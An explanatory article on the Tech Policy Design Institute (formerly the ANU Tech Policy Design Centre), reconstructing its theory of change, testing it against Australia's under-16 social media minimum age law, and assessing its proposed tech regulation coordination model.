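# The Tech Policy Design Centre's theory of change: designing technology policy deliberately

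## The organisation and the change it wants to bring about

The Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi, "the Institute") is an independent, non-profit think tank in Canberra, Australia. It works on tech policy, meaning the laws, rules, programs and institutions governments use to influence how people make and use technology. Johanna Weaver, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Sunita Kumar launched it in January 2025. It succeeded the Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC, "the Centre"), which Weaver had founded at the Australian National University (ANU) in 2021. Weaver and colleagues argue that people decide what technology becomes, that governments can therefore influence it, and that they do so better when they design policy carefully and with the people it affects.

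When the Institute launched, Information Age listed four activities for it: research, education, public commentary and community building. The magazine is published by the Australian Computer Society, one of the Institute's funders. The research began under the Centre with the Tech Policy Atlas, an open collection of tech policies from around the world. It now includes the AI Agency Tool, a method for assessing a country's AI capabilities. *Expanding AI sovereignty to AI agency*, by Hodgman, Lehdonvirta and Page, applies the tool to Australia.

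The education work started from a gap in the job market. Weaver told Women Love Tech's *Professor Johanna Weaver* that most people in the field had come to it indirectly, through law or something else, because nowhere in Australia taught it as a career. The public commentary is largely a podcast, on which Weaver has interviewed regulators, company executives and digital rights campaigners. The Tech Policy Design Institute lists episodes from as late as March 2026. "Community building" means bringing government, industry, civil society and academia together to work on a policy. The Centre also launched the Parliamentary Friends of Tech Policy.

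### From university pilot to independent institute

Weaver was a commercial litigator, then a diplomat, and until June 2021 Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations. ANU announced the new centre and its director together. InnovationAus reported in *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre* that the work would follow four themes (people, power, democracy and data). It also reported that Weaver wanted to "co-design a new generation of tech policy" with business, government, civil society and academia. iTnews reported in *ANU to set up a tech policy design centre* that the university had not yet set an opening date.

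Sources disagree about when the pilot began. *ANU invests in national tech policy capability*, published in the university's magazine *ANU Reporter*, dates it to September 2022, and How's *Tech Policy Design Centre proves its worth to ANU* repeats that date. The Centre was already working before then. *Major report calls for new tech regulation model*, an ANU press release of 12 May 2022, describes a finished Centre report that drew on 32 interviews and a comparison of 14 jurisdictions. Earlier still, auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet domain, interviewed Weaver as director of a "newly established" centre and told readers to expect its podcast in mid-December 2021.

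The Centre therefore began in the second half of 2021, between the end of Weaver's UN term and December. Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) also gives 2021, and Information Age's count of "three years of incubation" to the end of 2024 is consistent with that. The most likely explanation for the university's date is that it wrote September 2022 instead of September 2021 by mistake, though ANU may have meant a later formal stage of the pilot.

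On 7 February 2024, the university made the Centre permanent and placed it in the College of Law (ANU 2024). The Centre's nine-member advisory board met for the first time that day. Its members included Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator; Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator; David Masters, head of policy at the software company Atlassian; and Brett Solomon of the digital rights group Access Now.

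The Centre's permanent status lasted less than a year. In October 2024 ANU, facing a $250 million deficit, said it might cut up to 600 jobs. Capital Brief's *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite* then reported that the university had told the Centre's staff it would close at the end of the month. Weaver called this the "end of a chapter" and said the work would continue elsewhere. Brookes, in *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives*, listed the Centre among the initiatives affected by $55 million in cuts to innovation funding.

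Stoago's *What does Tech Policy Ltd do for the Australian Government?*, a web page that republishes business register data, gives 16 October 2024 as the date the company behind the Institute was incorporated and lists both organisations' names as its trading names. The Institute launched publicly on 20 January 2025, with money from government departments and technology companies.

Weaver became chief executive. Hawkins was chief strategy officer at launch. She had advised cabinet ministers and worked on Amazon's international policy team, and later became deputy executive director, according to the OECD's profile page *Zoe Hawkins*. Kumar had worked as an entrepreneur. At least six of the Centre's nine advisers stayed on, three on the Institute's board and three as special advisers. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, joined the special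 advisers.

The 2024 break changed who funded and owned the organisation, but hardly affected its people or aims. The wording of its mission changed slightly. An early profile, Policy Forum's *Johanna Weaver*, describes the Centre as co-designing "best practice governance frameworks". By 2023 the mission was to develop "fit-for-purpose tech policy frameworks" for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Institute's shorter version is to shape technology for the benefit of humanity. This keeps the final goal but omits the frameworks, so readers have to infer more of the reasoning that connects the Institute's work to that goal.

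### What a theory of change is

People who run or fund public-interest projects call that reasoning in between a theory of change. Network Impact's *Civic Tech Assessment Resources 1*, a guide for people who build technology for civic use, defines it as "an explicit statement of how change is expected to occur". An organisation that writes one sets out how its activities should lead, step by step, to the result it wants. This helps with both planning and evaluation, because the plan can fail at any step. A think tank might publish excellent research that no official reads, or persuade officials to adopt a policy that then has no effect.

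Some organisations in this field publish an explicit theory of change. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, describes its own in *What We Do* as a feedback loop in which it explains the incentives that drive technology companies and so builds the awareness needed to change them. Searches found no comparable document in which the Tech Policy Design Centre or the Institute applies the phrase to its own work. The Centre's theory has to be assembled from its mission statements, its reports and what its founders have told journalists.

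### Challenge, mission, method, outcome

The Tech Policy Design Centre came closest to stating its full theory of change in a directory that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hosted for the National AI Centre. In its entry, the organisation described itself under four headings.

- **Challenge.** Existing policy structures are struggling to keep up with technological innovation. The way people design and implement tech policy needs disrupting, and the "tech-governance eco-system" needs to mature.
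- **Mission.** To develop fit-for-purpose tech policy frameworks that shape technology for humanity's long-term benefit.
- **Method.** To foster mature public debate and conduct research together with industry, government, civil society and academia.
- **Outcome.** Frameworks that reward innovation, drive economic growth, strengthen democracy, enhance national security and help individuals and communities to thrive, online and offline.

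The key word is "mature", which Weaver explained to auDA as raising the level of everyone involved, "from the politicians, to the public servants, to industry and civil society". The Centre therefore aims first to influence the people who make policy, and it influences technology only through them. In this theory, research and debate make those people more capable, they design better policy, and that policy steers technology in ways that benefit society.

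Weaver's account of the challenge came from her time at the UN, where she met officials and executives from many countries, all "grappling with how to respond" to technology's effects. She concluded that the lag between innovation and regulation was itself doing harm. By February 2024 she could point to examples that most Australians knew: the data breaches at the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, and the arrival of ChatGPT.

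The outcome is the weakest part of the statement. It lists five goods but gives no way to tell whether a framework has delivered them, or what to do when they conflict. The Centre addressed the conflict in its May 2022 report, *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem*, which the law professor Bennett Moses (2024) supplied to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into AI in *Answers to Questions on Notice*. According to the report, the goals "are not mutually exclusive", but reaching all of them at once requires nuanced regulation that is "currently rarely evident".

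That is a reasonable hope, but it understates how much people disagree about the goals themselves. In an earlier paper sent to the same inquiry, Bennett Moses argues that technology regulation will usually have no single "best answer", because people rank values differently and tolerate different risks. One person may worry more about environmental risks and another about economic ones, and expertise cannot settle which of them is right. If so, describing regulation as "fit for purpose" never settles whose purpose it should serve.

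### Four claims

The chain rests on four claims about the world. The organisation's leaders have made each of them in public, but the organisation does not list them together.

1. People's choices shape technology.
2. Policy is one of the choices that count.
3. Carefully designed policy does better than hurried policy.
4. Design improves when government, industry, civil society and academia take part.

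**People's choices shape technology.** Weaver traces this idea to *Code 2.0*, a book by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig that she picked up towards the end of her first diplomatic posting. Lessig urged everyone to understand technology well enough to recognise that it "is plastic", meaning that people can rebuild it to work differently. Weaver told auDA that she found this liberating because it meant the public did not have to accept whatever technologists offered. The description of the Tech Policy Design Centre's podcast, *Tech Mirror*, makes the same point, that humans make technology and so can make it differently. This claim is about what is possible, and doesn't address who is able to change a technology or how hard that would be once millions of people depend on it.

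**Policy is one of the choices that count.** "We can – and must – shape technology through the power of policy," Hawkins told Startup Daily at the Institute's launch. A week later, in *New Australian tech-policy think-tank won't be 'anti-tech,' key official says* (Panichi, 2025), she said that developing policy need not always lead to legislation, and that it would be wrong to see policy moves in this area as hostile to technology. In 2021, Weaver had similarly called policy a tool that "complements tech innovation". The claim is easy to accept when policy includes almost anything a government does about technology. It is harder to say how much a middle-sized country can change products that companies mostly design elsewhere.

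**Carefully designed policy does better than hurried policy.** Weaver told auDA that many people associate "regulation" with red tape, and that she did not blame them given the "knee-jerk" tech policies she saw around the world. She argued for better design rather than less policy. The 2022 report likewise says that tech regulation is needed, but that "this imperative does not justify bad regulatory design".

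This claim is in tension with the Centre's own account of the problem. If policy lags behind technology, designing it with more care could make the lag worse, because care takes time. Weaver has called for both speed and care. In ANU Reporter's *New kit to deliver better tech policy*, an article about the Centre's Design Kit for policymakers, she said that Australia "urgently" needed to mature the way it designs tech policy, and in 2024 she spoke of policy innovation "at speed and scale". The two demands are compatible if most of the delay comes from inexperience and poor coordination, because more capable officials could be both quicker and more careful. They are much harder to reconcile if the delay comes from disagreement about what the policy should achieve.

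**Design improves when government, industry, civil society and academia take part.** The organisation names these four groups in nearly every description of itself, including the Tech Policy Design Centre's *Submission to Digital Platforms* (2023), a letter to the Australian Treasury. Weaver has given two reasons for involving them. When the advisory board first met, she said that designing regulation at the speed of innovation would take the "diverse experience and expertise" of all four. She also told auDA that the internet was too important for any one interest group to control exclusively, whether governments, companies or civil society.

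A policy process can satisfy one of these reasons without satisfying the others. A minister could learn what engineers know by hiring some, without involving companies in making policy. Involving all four groups might stop any one of them from dominating but still produce a muddled compromise. The list of four also includes ordinary users only through civil society, although the Centre's term "tech-ecosystem" covers everyone who makes, funds, sells, uses, studies or regulates digital technology.

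The claims build on one another. Careful drafting hardly matters if policy has little influence on technology, and there is not much point in gathering four sectors to help if careful drafting makes no difference. The claims also support different parts of the work. The podcast mostly spreads the idea that technology could be different, while the convening depends on the belief that wide participation improves the resulting policy.

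Even if all four are true, governments still have to adopt what the organisation helps to design, because a research centre cannot legislate. The organisation's general statements include little about how that happens. When the Centre published its 2022 proposals, Weaver recommended them to "any incoming government" that was serious about getting the most out of technology.

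## The claim that people choose the path technology takes

The first two of the four claims, about people's choices and about policy, support large hopes for technology. The Tech Policy Design Centre calls it a "foundational truth" that humans make technology. Weaver told auDA that, with the right tech policy, social media that builds meaningful connections and online shopping that lets customers control their data were "within reach". Lessig's *Code 2.0* provides much of the argument for this view.

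### Software as a kind of law

In *Code*, Lessig named four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way people have built a place or system. A council that wants drivers to slow down on a street can fine them for speeding, try to make speeding shameful, charge them to use the road, or lay speed bumps. The bumps slow every car, even if the driver doesn't know the speed limit or hopes to break it unnoticed.

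Online, the architecture is software, or "code". Programmers decide whether a site asks for a name, whether users can forward a message, and whether the company keeps a record of what they read. These decisions allow some conduct and prevent other conduct, much as laws do, though no parliament has voted on them. Harvard Law School's *Code Version 2.0*, a summary of the book, calls code "the most significant form of law" in cyberspace.

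Governments can therefore regulate people by regulating code. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) used the example of children's access to pornography. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website operator in the 1990s could not, because the internet's design did not convey a visitor's age. Lessig argued that a law could fix this by requiring software that conveyed it. Australia's minimum age for social media accounts relies on the same idea.

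If people can remake code, they can also remake it for the worse. Lessig worried that commerce was turning a fairly free internet into a tightly controlled one. Weaver shares this worry. She told auDA that "a few tweaks" could make the internet a tool of repression, and that this had already happened in parts of the world. So Lessig's argument shows that design decisions matter and that someone makes them, but it doesn't guarantee that the public or its government will make them.

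### Determinism and its critics

Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued for a version of this view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He pointed out that separate inventors often arrive at the same device around the same time, and that technology seldom advances far beyond existing knowledge and tools. Nuclear power, for instance, could not have been developed before the age of electricity.

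Heilbroner also thought determinism described only a particular period, when capitalism had sped up technical change but society's means of directing it were still rudimentary. On that view, better institutions would give people more control, which is close to what Weaver says about the lag between innovation and regulation.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue against the idea that technology follows a single best path. Sporting young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous. Designers tried many ways to satisfy these groups before the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle won, partly because air-filled tyres, introduced to reduce vibration, turned out to help riders win races.

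Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected similar studies in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). In one, Ruth Schwartz Cowan compared the electric refrigerator with a gas-powered rival that had no motor and made no noise. She attributed the electric model's success largely to the money and marketing of companies such as General Electric.

These histories are good evidence that technologies could have turned out differently, but weaker evidence that anyone can choose the outcome on the public's behalf. No government picked the safety bicycle, and General Electric backed the electric refrigerator for its own profit. Langdon Winner complained in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) that such research overlooked people who had no say in a design but had to live with it.

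The claim that people choose technology's path has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that some features of a technology could have been different. The histories establish this, but it is of little use to an official. The strong version is that a government can deliberately steer the whole path. Few governments have ever controlled enough of the research, money and users to do that.

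The organisation's theory depends on a middle claim, that a government can deliberately change particular features of a technology and that the changes will last despite efforts by companies and users to get round them. Most of the Institute's practical work, such as helping officials design better rules, requires only this claim, although its mission of shaping technology for the benefit of humanity sounds like the strong version.

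### Timing and competition

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Social media fits this pattern well. By the time Australia legislated, 96% of its 10- to 15-year-olds were using it, according to a government-commissioned study cited in *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

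Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily correct, keep alternatives available and look hard for early signs of error. It is also possible to change a technology after it is widely used. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and Australia ended the sale of leaded petrol for cars in 2002. That change succeeded but took decades, and drivers were less attached to leaded petrol than teenagers are to the apps their friends use.

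Competition can also limit people's control over the path technology takes. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military rivalry can produce something like determinism even though people make every decision. A country that turns down a technology that brings wealth or military power risks losing ground to countries that adopt it. Over time such technologies spread, whether or not most people would have preferred them. Firms face a milder form of the same pressure. For example, a platform that checks ages strictly may lose young users to one that doesn't.

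The usual reply to the objection about competition is that competitors can accept a common rule. The law can impose one on firms in the same market, but states need a treaty, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. However, industry could find substitutes for those chemicals, and no army depended on them. Competition is therefore a fairly weak objection to national rules about how a product treats its users, but a much stronger objection to the idea that a single country can set the pace of AI development.

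### A small country and foreign developers

Another problem for Australia is that it designs few of the products it wants to change. The Lowy Institute's November 2026 article *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* reports that only 12% of the world's AI capacity lies outside the United States and China, but mainly argues that smaller countries still have bargaining power. AI companies are counting on growth in wealthy markets, so governments can attach conditions to market access, and local authorities can use their planning powers over data centres.

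According to the article, a company might ignore one country's demands, but countries acting as a bloc have a better chance of success. The developers' home government can also resist these demands. That same month, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad.

The article's main precedent for Australian influence is social media, and its title describes Australia as having "tamed" the industry. The record of the minimum age law is a good test of that claim.

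### The test case: a minimum age for social media

Parliament passed the law in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, concentrated at first on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Platforms initially faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalties, as CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* explains.

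What counts as reasonable depends on the platform and on what is technically feasible, and a court would decide in a dispute. eSafety set out its own expectations in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a March compliance update. Platforms may not rely only on the age a user types in. They should combine several checks and ask for stronger proof when they have reason to doubt an earlier result.

Platforms changed their software. By mid-December 2025 they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, though many children had more than one and some accounts were inactive. Some platforms logged out every Australian user and required an age check to log back in. Others began using an age signal from Apple's App Store, or built models to spot children who had lied about their age. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that Meta removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts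 and uses AI to scan posts for clues to a user's age, such as birthday parties and school grades.

They also left large gaps. At least one platform invited users who had declared themselves under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Platforms that offered these users facial age estimation used a method with high error rates near age 16. Some allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, when good practice was no more than five. Most did not check age at or near sign-up, so a 13-year-old could enter a false birth date. One parent's report could fail because the platform required a lawyer's letter.

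eSafety has measured the effect twice. It surveyed 898 parents and carers in January and February 2026, and in March it collected the first follow-up data from a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families, which eSafety published in July.

| Measure | Before the law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 15 with an account, according to parents (eSafety) | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Under-16s with an account (eSafety) | 52.4% | 42.1% |
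| Under-16s using social media, with or without an account (eSafety) | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Parents reported a much larger fall than the longitudinal study found. The two groups differ, but parents may also be unaware of some use, since the study found that they had become less aware of social media use among some groups, particularly girls and children aged 10 to 12. MLex (2026) reports that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has described the result as a 20% decrease in account holding. This is the ten-point fall in the table as a share of the starting figure. Measured the same way, use fell by only about 5%.

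Independent data support this. University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 adolescents from before the law to three months after it. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. It rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover, so the law may have held back some growth among younger teenagers. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there is no sign that they switched to chatbots instead.

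Some children evaded the checks, and 15 to 19% of the Newcastle group reported using fake accounts. But in eSafety's survey, two-thirds of the parents whose children had kept accounts said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from companies failing to ask for proof, which stronger enforcement could change.

Enforcement has been slow. eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and aimed to decide on action by mid-2026. In June the government announced it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and widen the commissioner's powers to demand evidence, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the commissioner was using her new powers to prepare a Federal Court case against the five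 services, but the commissioner had not yet filed it. In November the High Court heard challenges to the law from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

eSafety considers it too early to tell whether the law makes children better off. In the first two months of 2026, it saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving underage accounts. But the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Even full compliance might do little for mental health. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that earlier reviews found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

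"Tamed" is too strong a word here. Australia got some of the world's largest companies to change their products. One was Meta, which thinks that age checks belong in operating systems and app stores. That counts against the view that a small country has no power over foreign developers. But the middle claim also requires changes to last despite resistance, and most Australian children who had accounts kept them or opened new ones. The law may matter more as an example. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws, and companies would find it much harder to resist all these countries together.

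### Agency does not pick a policy

If people can steer technology, they still have to decide where to steer it. In *Speech at Tech Policy Design Institute Fund launch*, Tim Ayres, Australia's industry and science minister, quoted the scientist Elanor Huntington: "AI does not happen to us. Choices made by people determine its future." He criticised the "hopelessness" of treating AI as something Australians cannot shape. He concluded that the country should adopt AI early, train workers and managers, and invest in digital infrastructure, because this would give Australia "a stake in the system" and give more Australians a say.

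Others have used the same claim to argue for restraint. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies and could do so again. Bill Simpson-Young and Tiberio Caetano, who lead Australia's Gradient Institute, signed it and explained why on *Tech Mirror*. The researcher Katja Grace had made the case at more length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which listed human reproductive cloning among the technologies that people had held back.

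Ayres also relies on the premises that early adopters gain influence over a technology and that AI "should not be regarded any differently" from earlier waves of technological change. Advocates of a pause reject the comparison because they think mistakes with advanced AI could be too severe to correct afterwards.

Collingridge's dilemma supports both sides of the argument. A country learns what a technology does by adopting it early, but early adoption also makes the technology hard to change. An Australian business that runs on a foreign company's AI model has more reason to want a say in how that model develops, but it would also find it harder to stop using the model if it doesn't get one.

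## Designing policy with government, industry and civil society

The third and fourth claims are that governments should design technology policy carefully and involve industry, civil society and academia, so that the resulting rules work. The Tech Policy Design Centre's *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem* (2022) is the fullest attempt to put these claims into practice. Its premise is that the need to regulate technology does not excuse badly designed rules.

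Weaver wrote the report with Sarah O'Connor, a research assistant at the Centre. In their view, a rule is good if it reduces the harm people do with a technology without unnecessarily limiting its benefits, and if the people who wrote it considered its effects on the whole tech-ecosystem.

### Who should regulate technology?

In March 2022 the Centre interviewed 32 senior people from 27 organisations, for about an hour each, and promised not to attribute their comments. Ten of the organisations were government departments or agencies. The others included Google, Microsoft, Atlassian, industry associations, university centres and campaign groups such as Reset Australia. The Centre also commissioned descriptions of how 14 jurisdictions, from Fiji to the European Union, organise their regulators.

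The main question was whether Australia should create a new technology regulator, give the work to existing regulators, or combine the two. None of the 32 interviewees wanted a single "super tech regulator", and none of the 14 jurisdictions had one. Interviewees feared it would become an unwieldy "everything regulator". They also thought it would mostly move the coordination problem, because privacy and competition specialists who deal with technology would work side by side but lose touch with colleagues who enforce the same laws in the rest of the economy.

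Interviewees preferred to give existing regulators more money and training. All accepted that new technologies might require new legal powers, but they disagreed about whether those powers required new bodies. A minority thought regulators' staff needed experience in the tech sector, an idea the head of one regulator called "rot". More than 70% wanted rules that specify an outcome and let companies work out how to achieve it.

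Some of these people had a stake in the answer, since a super-regulator might have absorbed any of the competition, communications, privacy and online safety regulators that took part. But people from companies and campaign groups, who had no such positions to protect, also rejected the idea. A bigger limitation is that a super-regulator is an extreme option. The finding is little help to a government deciding whether to create a narrower body, such as a regulator for AI alone, which is a more likely choice.

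Interviews record what experienced people believe, but two case studies in the report come closer to showing whether design affects results. In one, ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, worked from broad principles during the global financial crisis and could quickly approve unusual ways for companies to raise money. Listed companies raised A$88 billion in follow-up share sales in 2008–09, among the highest rates in the world. Australia had other advantages in that crisis, so the figure doesn't prove that the principles worked. However, ASIC could move fast because the government had given regulators more discretion almost a decade earlier, which suggests that policy can be both quick and careful if officials prepare in advance.

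Coordination worked less well in the other case. In 1984 the United States drafted a framework that divided the regulation of biotechnology among five agencies and added a committee to coordinate them. The agencies applied the framework inconsistently, companies looked for the easiest route to approval, and one agency approved uses that another had prohibited. In 1986 the government revised the framework so that a lead agency would handle any product that fell under more than one agency.

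### The TPRC Model

The Centre proposed the Tech Policy and Regulation Coordination (TPRC) Model. Weaver and O'Connor argued that Australian departments too often made tech policy in isolation. Their main example was a 2018 law to help security agencies deal with encryption. They thought the law had unintentionally hurt Australian businesses and undermined human rights. The government had also proposed a new online privacy code while it was still reviewing the Privacy Act.

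The 2022 version of the model had seven bodies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote of the diagram that "it's complicated", but defended the complexity. The Tech Policy Design Centre's first consultation question was how to simplify the model. The revised version, *Cultivating Coordination* (February 2023), has four bodies, one of which would run three tools.

| Task | 2022 version | 2023 version |
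|---|---|---|
| Ministers agree on priorities | Cabinet committee under the Prime Minister, quarterly | Ministerial meeting under the Prime Minister, monthly or before Cabinet considers a proposal |
| Heads of departments and regulators coordinate | Council with a full-time independent chair, quarterly | Council under the head of the Prime Minister's department, quarterly |
| Policy departments coordinate | Tech Policy Board, monthly | The Council does this |
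| Regulators coordinate | Tech Regulation Board, monthly | Tech Regulators Forum, quarterly |
| Outsiders contribute | Expert Forum of 25 appointed members, monthly | Public Policy Forums on particular subjects |
| Officials find experts | Expert Advisory Panel | Expert Directory |
| Staff support the other bodies | Secretariat, which also keeps a public register of policies | Coordination Office, which also runs the Policy Register, Forums and Directory |

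In the 2022 version, only the Cabinet committee would have had the power to make decisions. In the 2023 version, the ministerial meeting would prepare proposals for Cabinet and its existing committees. All the other bodies in both versions would advise and coordinate. Regulators would keep their legal independence, and the 2023 Council could not discuss enforcement action. The four regulators that took part in the interviews already make up the Digital Platform Regulators Forum. The Regulators Forum would build on it by adding ASIC and the banking and insurance regulator.

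The most important change for the fourth claim is to outsiders' role. The 25 members of the 2022 forum would have held two-year terms, received security clearances and met about two weeks before or after the officials' boards, so officials would have heard from them regularly. The 2023 forums are open to anyone, and people from charities, civil society and universities could claim a limited number of daily payments. But the forums have no fixed link to the Council's meetings and do not replace departments' own consultations, so although more people could take part than in the 2022 forum, they would probably have less influence.

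The Centre described the 2023 version as "largely cost-neutral". It needed new money for only one senior position, because departments and regulators would lend staff for two years at a time and split the Office's running costs equally. However, an equal share would take up far more of a small privacy regulator's budget than of the Treasury's.

### An example: companion chatbots

Suppose the communications department wants to restrict chatbots that pose as children's friends. The example is invented and leaves existing law aside. Under the 2023 version, the proposal might develop like this:

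1. The department enters its aim, consultation dates and a contact in the Policy Register. The Register alerts officials to another department's consultation on children's privacy at the same time.
2. The Coordination Office opens a Policy Forum, where developers, psychologists, parents and children's charities discuss what the chatbots do. The charities can claim daily payments but the companies cannot.
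3. The department uses the Expert Directory to find someone who knows how accurately software can estimate a child's age. The Office later publishes details of the work.
4. In the Regulators Forum, the online safety, privacy and competition regulators discuss who would deal with harmful conversations, stored secrets and manipulative selling. None of them can give the others orders.
5. The Council points out that age checks would make companies collect more data about children, and advises ministers about the conflict.
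6. The ministerial meeting puts one minister in charge and schedules the chatbot and privacy proposals for the same Cabinet meeting. Cabinet decides, and Parliament votes on any new law.

Step 6 makes somebody clearly responsible, which deals with the problem that the American biotechnology agencies had. The earlier steps would probably catch practical mistakes, such as a rule that no regulator could enforce. But coordination cannot settle whether protecting children from an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot matters more than their privacy or the comfort a lonely teenager might get from it.

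In the model, elected politicians settle such conflicts. Weaver and O'Connor keep the roles of politicians, policymakers and regulators separate as a check on power, and a senior public servant told the Centre that regulators should not make policy "outside of democratic processes". The model is good on who should decide but less satisfying on how. Because Cabinet meets in private, the public could follow every consultation and never learn why ministers put one value ahead of another.

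### Doubts about the model, and its reception

Rod Sims, the former competition regulator who later advised the Centre, questioned at the 2022 launch whether technology needed special treatment. According to How, in *Regulation*, he warned that people who insist technology is different may invite more rules written specifically for it. Weaver replied that every sector is unique, but that regulators had spent decades learning about the others. The 2023 report accordingly describes the model as a "stepping stone", with "tech regulation" expected to become ordinary regulation once officials have enough experience.

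Weaver wanted the next government to adopt the model, but no Australian government appears to have done so. The conditions had looked favourable, because Labor members of a parliamentary committee had recommended a council of technology regulators before the report came out, and Labor won the election nine days after the launch. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum is the closest thing to the model, but regulators announced it in March 2022, while the Centre was still conducting its interviews. At the launch of the Institute's fund, Ayres praised its potential to shape debate but did not mention the model.

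The model has not been adopted, so nobody has tested whether it produces better policy. The evidence that coordination helps consists mainly of interviewees' opinions and examples of policy that went wrong without it. The lack of adoption doesn't show that the design was bad, since the model would have required a prime minister to chair frequent meetings on technology and departments to share control of their proposals. Interviewees had joked about turf wars between agencies, and these may have been a bigger obstacle than the cost.

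### The Design Kit and the courses

The Tech Policy Design Kit was a more modest project that needed no Cabinet decision. Giggacher reported that the Centre would develop it with the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, and a taskforce in the Prime Minister's department. The Centre launched a trial version in mid-2022 at a workshop for senior public servants, technology executives, academics and industry associations.

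In *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run*, Riley described the kit's first three modules, which covered principles for tech policy, the process of making it, and plain explanations of subjects such as AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. The Centre was also working on a guide to what different government bodies do and another on how Australian technology companies raise money.

Weaver told Riley that officials often misunderstood how a technology worked, while companies often joined the process so late that they could only tweak a policy. The kit would explain the basics to both, so that they could spend meetings on harder questions. It was also meant for small local companies with no staff to deal with government. This is a practical response to these problems, and it fits the theory that more capable people make better policy. Civil society is less visible in the kit. Giggacher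 mentioned consultation with civil society and a planned module for it, but Weaver said the trial version's principles came from consultation with industry and government.

The courses had the same purpose. ANU Reporter announced Australia's first dedicated tech policy curriculum in February 2024. Women Love Tech reported that a pilot course would begin in April and that industry and government experts would complete the design. After the Centre closed, Information Age reported that the Australian Computer Society would support the Institute in developing professional courses for people who make tech policy.

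The public evidence on both the kit and the courses covers launches and plans, but not how many officials used the kit, how many people completed a course, or whether either changed a policy. Effects on policy are hard to trace because officials rarely record where they learned what they know about AI, but a survey of the workshop's participants a year later would have been an inexpensive way to start measuring them.

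### Process and ethical principles

Governments have also tried to guide technology by publishing ethical principles. In 2019, Australia's federal government released its AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that include fairness, privacy and transparency. They are clearer than the TPRC Model on part of the chatbot question. Under the transparency principle, people should be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system, so a chatbot should not pass itself off as a human friend. But the principles don't assign a regulator to check compliance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The TPRC Model identifies who would consider the problem but doesn't specify what a chatbot may pretend to be.

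The Centre's Design Kit began with principles, and Weaver and O'Connor wanted policy that would reinforce "liberal, democratic values, and fundamental human rights". Their work is better understood as an attempt to put principles into practice than as a preference for practical design over abstract ethics, which is a possible reading but not how the Centre described its work. A document on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum, calls defining values "only the first step" before putting them into practice. It adds that cooperation based on values can be especially useful where formal regulation has limited reach, for example when a technology is still new.

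The biotechnology case study shows the danger of treating value conflicts as technical questions. In the 1990s American officials and companies wanted regulators to assess only harm to people, animals and the environment, while European consumers and activists wanted them to weigh social and ethical concerns too. Companies underestimated the opposition and kept promoting genetically modified crops, and a European consumer movement won a moratorium on them. Better technical information would not have resolved that dispute. The Centre's public forums could let people raise such concerns early, if officials used the forums for more than gathering expertise.

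### Funding and independence

Microsoft sponsored the 2022 report and, with ANU, supported the 2023 one. Microsoft staff took part in more than one of the interviews. Belinda Dennett, the company's director of corporate affairs, helped peer-review the 2022 report, spoke at its launch and praised it in the ANU press release.

The Tech Policy Design Centre said it kept full independence in its research and complete control over what it published. A university ethics committee approved the study, but ethics approval mainly protects research participants and doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. The report was reviewed by academics, anonymous reviewers and Dennett, a sponsor's employee. Her review gave the sponsor a chance to influence the text, although the Centre disclosed her name.

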